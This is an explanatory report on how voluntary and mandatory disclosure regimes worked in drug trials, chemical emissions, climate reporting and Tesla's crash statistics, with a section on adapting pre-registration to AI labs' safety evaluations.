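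Leaving out trials and reporting others too favourably also exaggerated the size of the drugs' benefit. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as the difference between the average results for drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. On this scale, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect was 0.41 based on the journal articles. Based on the FDA's data, it was 0.37 for the published trials and 0.31 for all 74. Leaving out trials therefore added roughly 0.06 to the apparent effect, and favourable reporting added about 0.04. Together they inflated it by 32% overall, and by between 11% and 69% for individual drugs.

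An error of this size can lead researchers to recruit too few patients for later trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41, a trial needs about 93 patients in each group. If the true effect is 0.31, it needs about 163, and a trial with only 93 has about a 56% chance of detecting the effect. Researchers who trusted the journals might therefore have wrongly concluded that a drug did not work.

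All 12 drugs beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials, so the FDA had not approved useless medicines. The FDA had good information, but the doctors who chose between drugs saw a distorted version of it. The researchers could not tell whether trials went unpublished because sponsors never submitted articles or because journals rejected them. They also left out articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in those articles.

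### The journals act before Congress

A 1997 US law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and required the registration of some trials for serious or life-threatening diseases. The site opened in 2000, but few sponsors used it at first. *Clinical Trial Registration*, a September 2004 statement by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, still described registration as "largely voluntary". It said that the committee's 11 member journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

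The rule was effective because it required registration at the start of a trial, when sponsors do not yet know whether the trial will succeed. They have to register every trial to keep the chance of publishing the successful ones in a leading journal, so any trial that fails is already on the public record. If the editors had required registration only when a sponsor submitted an article, the failures would have stayed hidden.

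Some sponsors registered their trials but left out required information. In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) complained that certain drug companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, which US law required. The editors adopted a list of 20 items from the World Health Organization, including the main outcome and when researchers would measure it, and said they would treat an entry with uninformative answers as inadequate. A legislature could have written the same list, but the editors could also judge each entry and reject an article if its trial's entry was inadequate.

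Registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005. The editors had expected sponsors to object that registration would cause delays and reveal their plans to competitors. Two years after the policy took effect, they reviewed it in a second editorial, *Clinical trial registration*, and called the response "overwhelming".

Congress was still considering a broader law in May 2005 and passed one in 2007. *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, identifies it as Title VIII of the FDA Amendments Act. The law required sponsors to register most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage and to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The journals had not required results to be posted, so their rule could reveal that a trial had taken place but could not make anyone publish what it found.

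The registry held 293,889 studies in January 2019, according to its own page, *Trends, Charts, and Maps* (2019). By July 2026 it held 593,334, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2026), which cites the registry's figures. These totals do not show how many trials are unregistered. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 earlier studies and estimated that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Nearly half of published trials were still unregistered ten years after the journals' rule, partly because many journals do not enforce such a rule.

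### Whether reporting improved

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to Turner's earlier study, compared 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013 with the FDA's reviews. The FDA judged half of the trials positive, as it had for the older drugs. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10, and by almost nothing when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

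The paper's list of trials also allows a rough check of whether registered trials are published more often. Eight of the 15 unsuccessful trials have a registry number, and all eight were published. Six of the seven without a number were not. This fits the argument for registration very well, but five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's practices may explain most of the pattern.

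Registration does not prevent a sponsor from changing its analysis. The sponsor of two of the registered trials combined them in one article and used a different method from the planned one to account for patients who dropped out. The drug appeared to work under that method, but Turner and colleagues found no significant effect when they pooled the same two trials using the planned method. Readers can detect such a change from the registry entry, but only if they compare the plan with the article. An article can also report accurate numbers and summarize them misleadingly. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which covered 105 antidepressant trials, found five articles that reported an unsuccessful result but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked.

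The improvement may have had other causes. Antidepressant makers faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials in these years, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved substantially without any new rules.

### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for the effect of registration in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did.

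Nearly all trials of this size are published, so a change in the number of unpublished trials cannot easily explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin suspected that earlier researchers had been free to choose their best outcome after seeing the data. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones had.

The strongest evidence comes from the later group, in which 12 of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been able to present those outcomes as the main ones, between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, close to the earlier rate. The exact number depends on how many of the 12 also succeeded on the main outcome.

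Still, Kaplan and Irvin did not claim to have shown a cause, and comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute also became more closely involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin could largely rule out a shift toward testing new treatments against existing ones, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo for comparison.

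The outcomes that trials measured also changed. About half of the earlier trials judged success by a measurement such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can often improve without preventing any illness. Only four of the later trials did so. This change does not explain the fall in the share of trials that found a benefit, because the share also fell among trials that counted deaths or illness, from roughly half of the earlier ones to one of 21 later ones.

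A more serious problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their researchers may have registered after the work was well advanced. If they registered before seeing the results, registration could still have held them to a plan, but it probably did not lead them to make one. The study is therefore better evidence for fixing the main outcome in advance than for any particular registry.

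### A legal duty that nobody has paid for breaking

The 2007 law required sponsors to post their results, generally within one year of a trial's end. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under this requirement had no results on the registry. On 30 March it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, to ask for "voluntary compliance" with the legal requirement.

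The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. At that rate, a sponsor that is a year late on one trial could owe $3.65 million. But *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, from McDermott, another law firm, reports that the agency had sent only 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, had followed up with a formal notice eight times, and had never imposed a fine. The follow-up antidepressant study estimated that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines.

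About 70% of the trials did have results, so a duty without penalties still has some value. Some sponsors comply simply because the law requires it, while others have a practical reason to. McDermott notes that companies applying to sell a product must certify that they have met the registry's requirements. This may be a stronger incentive than an unused fine, since a false certificate could endanger the application. The incentive does not extend to trials of drugs that the company has abandoned.

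The 29.6% figure also depends heavily on which studies are counted. Only 79,112 of the 593,334 studies on the registry, or 13%, had results in July 2026, but that total includes studies that are still running, studies that only observe patients, and foreign trials outside the American law. The FDA had to exclude such cases to find the share that was overdue. Its figure cannot show how many of the missing results were unfavourable. Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing such results, but the list also included publicly funded researchers, some of whom may just not have done the paperwork.

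The FDA knew whom to contact because the sponsors had registered their trials. Registration removes much of the doubt that protects silent firms in Dye's model, even if the regulator never punishes anyone.

### What AI evaluations could borrow

An AI lab could register an evaluation in much the same way. Before testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, for example, it would file a plan that named the model version, the test, the main score, the number of attempts at each task, and the result that would count as dangerous. It would later report its results against that plan, so outsiders could notice if a result was missing or if the lab had moved the threshold or substituted a more flattering score. If the plan itself was sensitive, the lab could file it confidentially with a regulator, as drug companies do with the FDA, and the public would learn only that the test was due.

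Registration works better for drug trials than it would for AI tests, because trials are slow and expensive. A large trial needs hundreds of patients, many doctors and the approval of an ethics committee, so a sponsor cannot easily rehearse it in secret. An AI lab can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and register the test the next morning. The registration date would prove very little unless an outside organisation controlled the test, for example by withholding the questions until the lab had registered and then recording every attempt.

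Models also change while labs test them, whereas the tablet in a late-stage trial is normally the one that patients will later buy. A lab that finds its model giving dangerous advice ought to retrain it and test again, and a fixed plan would discourage this. An AI registry would therefore have to accept dated amendments. It would also have to list each version separately, because results for one version might be weak evidence about the next.

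Registering every test would be impractical, since AI labs run them continually during training. The journal editors faced a milder form of this problem. They exempted early trials that mainly look for harmful side effects, and required registration for those meant to change how doctors treat patients. The closest equivalent to the second group in AI would be the tests a lab relies on when deciding whether to release a model or start using it internally.

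An equivalent of the journals is harder to find in AI. Journals could require registration because sponsors wanted to publish in them, but a lab can publish system cards on its own website without an editor's approval. Large customers, including governments, could insist on registered evaluations before they buy. That would give labs a reason to register tests of the models they sell, but not of those they keep for themselves.

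## Chemical emissions and climate reporting

Turner and colleagues could show how journals distorted the evidence on antidepressants because the FDA held a fuller record of the trials. Researchers can similarly test American chemical companies' voluntary promises against the toxic emissions reports that the law has required from factories since 1987. In climate reporting, by contrast, companies answered voluntary questionnaires for years before some governments made answering the questions a legal duty.

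### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says a similar plant in West Virginia had a serious release the next year, and Congress responded in 1986 with a law on emergency planning and the public's right to know. The law created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public record of what each factory releases, transfers as waste and keeps on site. It now covers more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories, according to EPA's *TRI Overview*, and companies must report by 1 July each year.

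The inventory relies on publicity rather than limits on emissions, and EPA says this publicity gives companies a strong incentive to do better. It can have that effect because every factory above a certain size reports on the same chemicals for the same period, so a newspaper can easily find the worst polluter in a county.

The companies still estimate their own releases and can change how they do it. *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that EPA could not tell whether a fall in reported waste came from cleaner production, lower output or a new method of estimation. When EPA surveyed a sample of factories about their 1989 and 1990 reports, nearly 70% attributed at least part of the change in their emissions to changes in production.

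EPA had also wanted to ask companies how much waste they had prevented, but it had to drop the question after the White House budget office objected that it would burden industry. Under a legal duty to report, companies could no longer choose what to report or when, but they still did the measuring themselves, and lobbying or paperwork rules could still weaken the questions.

### Responsible Care

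Bhopal also damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. It was meant to improve their environmental and safety record and, with it, public opinion.

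Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limit on pollution. For example, one code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could have complied just by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never expelled any.

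King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the TRI to test whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members tended to be large and owned about a third of the factories.

Adding up pounds of emissions would have been misleading, because the inventory includes both chemical weapons and food colouring. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A factory's total for the year was

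E = Σ w_c × e_c

where e_c is the number of pounds of chemical c that it released and w_c is the chemical's weight. The weight is 1 divided by the size of accidental spill, in pounds, that requires an emergency report. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

Large factories usually pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what each factory would normally emit given its number of employees, its branch of the industry and the year, and judged it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

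Members polluted more than non-members of the same size in the same branch, and they were also more common in the dirtier branches. They did not catch up, even though the worst polluters had the most to learn from the programme. Once the researchers had allowed for differences such as size, non-members' annual reductions in toxicity-weighted emissions were about 11 percentage points larger after the programme began than before, while members' were only about two points larger.

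The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than those figures suggest. When King and Lenox compared companies with their own past, which controls for lasting differences between them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it might have missed a real effect. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully than others. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster.

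Later estimates, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, controlled more carefully for differences between companies that join and those that don't. They imply that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

King and Lenox suggested that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Without it, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could have learned from the differences. Once good and bad performers had signed the same principles, a company could point to its membership after an accident as proof that it had taken care. In the economic models of disclosure, a firm with bad news hides among firms that have nothing to report, but here it could hide among firms that had publicly promised to behave well.

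King and Lenox thought the programme might still have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it and pushing them to improve. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by almost half over the decade. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the main reasons were public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

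### What outside certification added

The industry resisted the findings at first and then acted on them. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that the industry changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a way to discipline companies that did not comply. He thought these changes had helped, citing later research in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

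Emissions data do not support his claim. The programme made outside certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

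The most likely explanation is that certifiers checked for procedures rather than for reductions in pollution. If a code requires a procedure, an honest auditor can confirm that it exists even if the plant pollutes as much as before. An audit of an AI lab against its own safety framework could have the same problem.

King and Lenox could expose the shortcomings of Responsible Care because the TRI had figures on both members and non-members. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No such register exists for most of what AI labs promise.

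### The 33/50 programme

In February 1991 EPA started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to voluntarily cut releases and transfers of 17 highly toxic chemicals. The national targets were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Each participant could set its own goal, choose a later starting year and decide how to make the cuts. EPA publicly recognised participants and did not penalise those that dropped out.

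EPA's *The 33/50 Program* reports that releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals had fallen by 824 million pounds, or 55%, by 1995, which beat the target. How much of this reduction the programme caused is disputed.

EPA invited more than 8,100 companies, and GAO counted 1,242 that joined. Those that joined had produced about 62% of the emissions in 1988. By 1992, emissions of the 17 chemicals had fallen by 596 million pounds, or 40%. GAO breaks down the fall as follows.

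| Part of the fall, 1988–1992 | Million pounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, before the programme began | 238 | 40% |
| Participants, 1991–1992 | 246 | 41% |
| Non-participants, 1991–1992 | 112 | 19% |

At most 41% of the fall could therefore be a direct result of companies joining. EPA counted from 1988, so its total included reductions made before the programme existed. Emissions of chemicals in the inventory that the programme did not target also fell by 34% between 1988 and 1992.

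EPA replied that the pace changed once the programme began. From 1990 to 1992, emissions of the targeted chemicals fell by 29%, while emissions of the other chemicals fell by 12%. Participants cut their emissions of the targeted chemicals by 34%, compared with 22% for non-participants. If participants would have cut emissions by only 22% without joining, the programme accounts for nearly 90 million pounds of the reduction, or about 15% of the total fall since 1988.

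Even this estimate could be too high or too low. Companies that already planned large cuts had the most reason to sign up, since they would get credit for what they meant to do anyway. But some non-participants may have cut emissions because the programme drew attention to the 17 chemicals, in which case the comparison understates its effect. Regulation also gave companies reasons to cut emissions. An international treaty was phasing out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. EPA had also chosen chemicals that new air pollution law was about to regulate, and companies that cut early could get more time to comply with it.

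Studies of individual factories reached opposite conclusions. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 factories owned by 197 companies that had all joined the 33/50 programme. They found that factories that had made their own commitment to the programme did no better on emissions between 1991 and 1995 than those that had not. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating factories reduced their releases significantly faster than others between 1988 and 1995.

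Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison group. Vidovic and Khanna compared factories within companies that had pledged to cut emissions, so the factories that made no separate commitment may have been cutting too. They chose this design to study commitments that brought a factory no publicity of its own, since a company earned the same public credit however many of its factories took part. Their result is good evidence that such commitments do little, but weaker evidence that the whole programme did nothing.

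### From questionnaires to climate law

Vidovic and Khanna relied on the mandatory inventory because they distrusted voluntary data. They cited research by Kim and Lyon on a register where American companies could voluntarily report their greenhouse gas reductions. Kim and Lyon compared electricity companies' reports with their emissions and found that participants as a group reported reductions while their total emissions rose. A company could do this without lying, because the register allowed it to report individual projects that had cut emissions and leave out the rest of its business.

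Fixing this required an agreed way to count a whole company's emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which an environmental research institute and a business association first published in 2001, divides these emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, for example from its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions in its chain of suppliers and customers.

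CDP, a non-profit founded as the Carbon Disclosure Project, built its questionnaires on these categories. Since the early 2000s it has sent the questionnaires to large companies on behalf of investors. Answering is voluntary, but CDP can publicly mark a company that does not respond when investors ask it to, so the company cannot count on its silence going unnoticed.

In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), a group of business and finance experts set up by an international body of financial regulators, published 11 recommended disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Among other things, it asked companies to test their strategy against different climate scenarios. CDP soon redesigned its questionnaire to match the recommendations.

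Governments then began to make the recommendations compulsory. New Zealand passed a law in 2021, and Britain extended its requirements from listed companies to other large ones in 2022. In 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board, which belongs to the same foundation as the body that writes accounting rules for most of the world, issued a climate standard called IFRS S2, which kept the TCFD's four headings. The task force disbanded later that year. IFRS S2 binds companies only where a government adopts it. Australia began to phase in a version for its largest companies in 2025.

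| Voluntary definition | What later rules did with it |
|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | IFRS S2, EU standards and a Californian law all require them |
| Scope 3 | Optional in many cases under the TCFD, but required by IFRS S2, with extra time at first |
| The TCFD's four headings | IFRS S2 and Britain's rules both use them |
| Testing strategy against climate scenarios | IFRS S2 requires it, in a form suited to the company's circumstances |

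This is the strongest precedent for AI developers' claim that their voluntary practices shape later law. The definitions carried over almost unchanged, and the international standard became stricter than the voluntary one on scope 3.

The precedent has a limit, though. Companies helped write both the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and the TCFD recommendations, but they had to agree on definitions that would also apply to their competitors. An index that a single lab designs, applies and publishes is at a much earlier stage.

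### What the voluntary climate reports left out

Companies did not always report well, even when the definitions were good. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues examined what companies disclosed after declaring support for the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to recognise text about climate and sort it by the task force's recommendations, then applied it to the reports of more than 800 supporters.

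Declaring support did little to change what companies disclosed. They wrote mostly about governance and risk management, which they could cover with general descriptions of committees and procedures. They wrote less about strategy and about metrics and targets, which would have told investors more about the money at stake. Bingler and colleagues called the support mostly "cheap talk" and concluded that only mandatory disclosure would solve the problem. Their method measures what a report discusses, so it cannot detect a false figure. Companies with little exposure to climate risk may also have had little to say about strategy, though the overall pattern is still what selective disclosure would produce.

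Marquis, Toffel and Zhou measured selectivity more directly in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), using data on 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. For each company, they compared the share of relevant environmental indicators it disclosed with the same share after weighting each indicator by the damage it represented:

selective disclosure = share of indicators disclosed − share of damage disclosed

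Suppose a company has four relevant indicators, and one of them, its greenhouse gas emissions, accounts for 90% of the damage it does. If it publishes only the other three, it has disclosed 75% of its indicators but only 10% of its damage. A reader who counted disclosures instead of weighting them by damage would think the company fairly open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index could weight its questions by risk in the same way.

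Marquis and colleagues found that companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed, even though they had more to hide. This was particularly true in countries where companies faced more scrutiny and were more exposed to international norms. Activists and journalists watch an oil company closely and would notice if it left out its emissions. They are more likely to miss an omission by a less prominent company. The finding gives defenders of voluntary disclosure some support, but such scrutiny depends on outsiders knowing roughly how much damage a company does before it reports. Marquis and colleagues could use independent estimates of environmental damage, but nobody has an equivalent for the risks of a model that a lab uses only internally.

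### When the mandate does not arrive

The move from voluntary standards to law has since been reversed in some places. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share markets, adopted a rule that borrowed heavily from the TCFD. To reduce opposition, it had dropped scope 3 emissions and limited scopes 1 and 2 to larger companies for which the figures were material. Opponents sued anyway, and the commission suspended the rule the next month. In March 2025, after a change of government, it voted to stop defending the rule in court, and no company ever had to report under it.

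The European Union had gone furthest, with a 2022 directive that would have required about 50,000 companies to report on sustainability. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt about 80% of them. The final changes, which the EU approved in February 2026, exempted even more and kept the requirement only for companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover.

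California passed two laws in 2023 that apply to large companies doing business in the state, wherever they are based. One requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027. The state's regulator set the first deadline for 10 August 2026. The other requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a climate risk report that follows the TCFD recommendations or a successor such as IFRS S2. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked the climate risk law while it considered a challenge from business groups, but let the emissions law go ahead.

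The definitions used in emissions reporting have lasted much better than the legal duties to report. A company that reports under California's emissions law uses the same three scopes that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol set out a quarter of a century ago, and a future American government could revive a federal rule without inventing new ones. But these definitions don't oblige any company to report. An overseer who accepts weak voluntary figures now because a law will strengthen them later is relying on that law to pass, survive in court and survive the next change of government. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the law has only about a 34% chance of lasting.

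Relying on a later mandate is also risky because what companies volunteer depends on whether they expect one. A company that expects mandatory reporting in three years has good reason to start early, learn how to do it and help shape the rules. If the law then looks unlikely, that reason disappears, and the companies with the worst figures gain most by stopping.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory within two years of the Bhopal disaster, without waiting for a voluntary standard to mature. The US chemical industry launched its voluntary program, Responsible Care, after that. Factories still file reports to the inventory every July.

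## Tesla's crash statistics and the US reporting order

Tesla voluntarily publishes a safety figure about its driver-assistance systems and files legally required crash reports, so outsiders can compare the two. Since 2018 it has published how many miles its cars travel between crashes while using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required Tesla and other companies to report serious crashes involving such systems.

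### Miles between crashes

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Tesla presented these figures alongside a US average of one crash per 702,000 miles, from 2023 data. The Autopilot figure is about nine times the US average, so many readers would conclude that Autopilot makes driving nine times as safe.

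Tesla's newer figures cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets but still needs an attentive driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the totals Tesla published in February 2026.

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
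| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

The first row comes from 830 collisions in about 4.4 billion miles. FSD looks eight times as safe as the average American driver, but only 2.4 times as safe as a person driving a Tesla with features such as automatic emergency braking. Even with FSD off, those cars travel more than three times as far between collisions as the US average, which means that much of the eightfold gap is not due to FSD.

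Tesla adds up records from its whole fleet instead of taking a sample. Teslarati reported that Tesla counts a crash if an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and attributes the crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. Tesla counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

Tesla has also changed what it measures. According to Goodall's *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), Tesla at first separated cars driven without Autopilot into those with and without active safety features. In January 2022 it revised its past reports to show only two categories, with and without Autopilot. In November 2025 it switched its main claim from Autopilot and FSD combined to FSD alone. The 2025 change made the comparison fairer, but anyone tracking the figure over time has to start a new series after each revision.

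### What the national average counts

In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of Tesla's method, and the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026) carried the story. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's statistics for the investigation, and ten of them called the company's safety report misleading marketing.

| | Tesla's figure | National average |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a crash | An airbag or other restraint deployed | A tow truck removed a vehicle |
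| Roads | Mostly motorways | All roads |
| Average age of vehicles | 4.1 years | 12.8 years |
| Drivers | Tesla owners | All drivers |

Tesla's reported safety advantage depends heavily on how a crash is defined. Many crashes that need a tow truck are too mild to set off an airbag, so the national count includes accidents that Tesla leaves out of its own. The federal data also record airbag deployments, which Tesla could have used. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, used them in an analysis for Reuters, Tesla's advantage with driver assistance fell from ten times to about three.

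Even the corrected comparison implies that Teslas driven without Autopilot crash about twice as often as the average American car, which is hard to believe of fairly new cars with modern safety features. If Autopilot's 6.36 million miles per crash is about three times the national figure for airbag crashes, that figure must be roughly 2 million, compared with 993,000 for Teslas driven without Autopilot. One likely reason for the gap is that drivers switch Autopilot off on more difficult roads. Another is that Tesla also counts crashes in which a restraint such as a seat-belt tensioner fired but no airbag did.

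The age of the vehicles matters because most manufacturers have recently added features that prevent crashes, such as blind-spot monitoring. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compared Tesla's claim to boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber. He notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla itself acknowledges the age of the average American car, but readers who see only the headline figure will miss this caveat.

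The five-second rule affects whether Tesla counts a crash as happening with or without the system. If a driver sees danger, takes over, and crashes six seconds later, the crash counts as one without the system. NHTSA uses a limit of 30 seconds. Tesla's rule still attributes more crashes to the system than counting only those in which the system was on at the moment of impact.

### Adjusting for roads and drivers

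Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets because they have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. A system that people use mainly on motorways can therefore look safe even if it makes driving more dangerous on both kinds of road, as in this invented example.

| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 90 million | 40 million |
| Motorway crashes | 30 | 10 |
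| City miles | 10 million | 60 million |
| City crashes | 20 | 60 |
| Miles per crash, all roads | 2.0 million | 1.4 million |

With the system on, cars crash a third more often per mile on motorways and twice as often in cities, yet they travel 40% further between crashes overall. The mix of miles distorts the total here, much as the mix of short and long tasks can distort Anthropic's automation figure. The remedy is to calculate the crash rate separately for each type of road and then apply the same mix of roads to both groups:

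adjusted crash rate = Σ (share of miles on road type r × crash rate on road type r)

If the system had covered 40 million motorway miles and 60 million city miles at the same rates, it would have had about 133 crashes, compared with 70 without it.

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Goodall, then at a state transport research centre in Virginia, made this kind of adjustment to Tesla's quarterly figures. He estimated the mix of roads from a study that recorded everyday driving in the same models, and drivers' ages from owner surveys. In Tesla's figures, cars using Autopilot had a crash rate 43% lower than cars with only active safety features. After he adjusted for road type, the difference shrank to 10%.

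Adjusting for driver age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%. This adjustment applies to the comparison between Tesla owners and the general public, so it does not cancel the remaining 10% difference, which is between Teslas and other Teslas. Goodall could not complete the comparison with the public because Tesla had not made clear how severe a crash had to be to count.

The study used Tesla's older figures, and its road data came from a limited group of drivers, so the 10% figure is weak evidence about today's FSD. The study still shows that the choice of comparison group can account for most of an apparent safety benefit.

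### Tesla's defence

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, but it has defended its figures in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), a reply to a Washington Post article about fatal crashes. Tesla argued that the newspaper had relied on anecdotes from plaintiffs' lawyers about drivers who misused the system, while Tesla's own figures were based on billions of miles. It also said that the driver is always responsible and that Autopilot, when used properly, improves safety on every class of road.

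Tesla is right that a handful of crashes cannot establish a rate. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas also removes much of the effect of vehicle age and some of the difference between drivers. Billions of miles of data make the result very precise, but they do not correct for differences in road type, so the comparison is still wrong.

Tesla has also pointed out that its count includes crashes that other people caused. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Shows Little To No Improvement For 2023* reports that, by the company's account, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind in more than 35% of Autopilot crashes. The national average also includes drivers who were hit from behind, so counting these crashes does not make the comparison unfair to Tesla. Autopilot may also have contributed to some of them by braking for no good reason.

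Tesla makes a much better defence in *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence it assembled to support its application for European approval of FSD. The dashboard compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, on each class of road separately. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads, 50% fewer on the streets that connect neighbourhoods to them, and 40% fewer on local streets. At these rates, a car using FSD would travel between 1.7 and 3.2 times as far between major collisions, which would still be a large benefit.

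In the same document, Tesla lists factors it did not control for, including traffic, weather, time of day and the difficulty of the situation, and warns that its results are not estimates of cause and effect. For example, drivers may still switch FSD off when a local street gets busy. Tesla wrote this account for regulators who could refuse permission to sell the product, and it is more careful than the account Tesla gives customers.

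### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) made crash reporting compulsory. The agency first served the order on 108 companies (Inside Global Tech, 2021). The order covers makers of "Level 2" systems, such as Autopilot and FSD, which need a supervising driver. It also covers makers and operators of more automated systems, such as those in driverless taxis.

A company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. The rules for more automated systems also cover crashes that require a tow truck and many that cause only property damage.

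| Version | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Report the most serious crashes within one day, with an update on the tenth day |
| August 2021 | No change of substance |
| May 2023 | A five-day deadline for less serious crashes and a new definition of "engaged" |
| June 2025 | Five days for the most serious crashes, and monthly reports for the rest |

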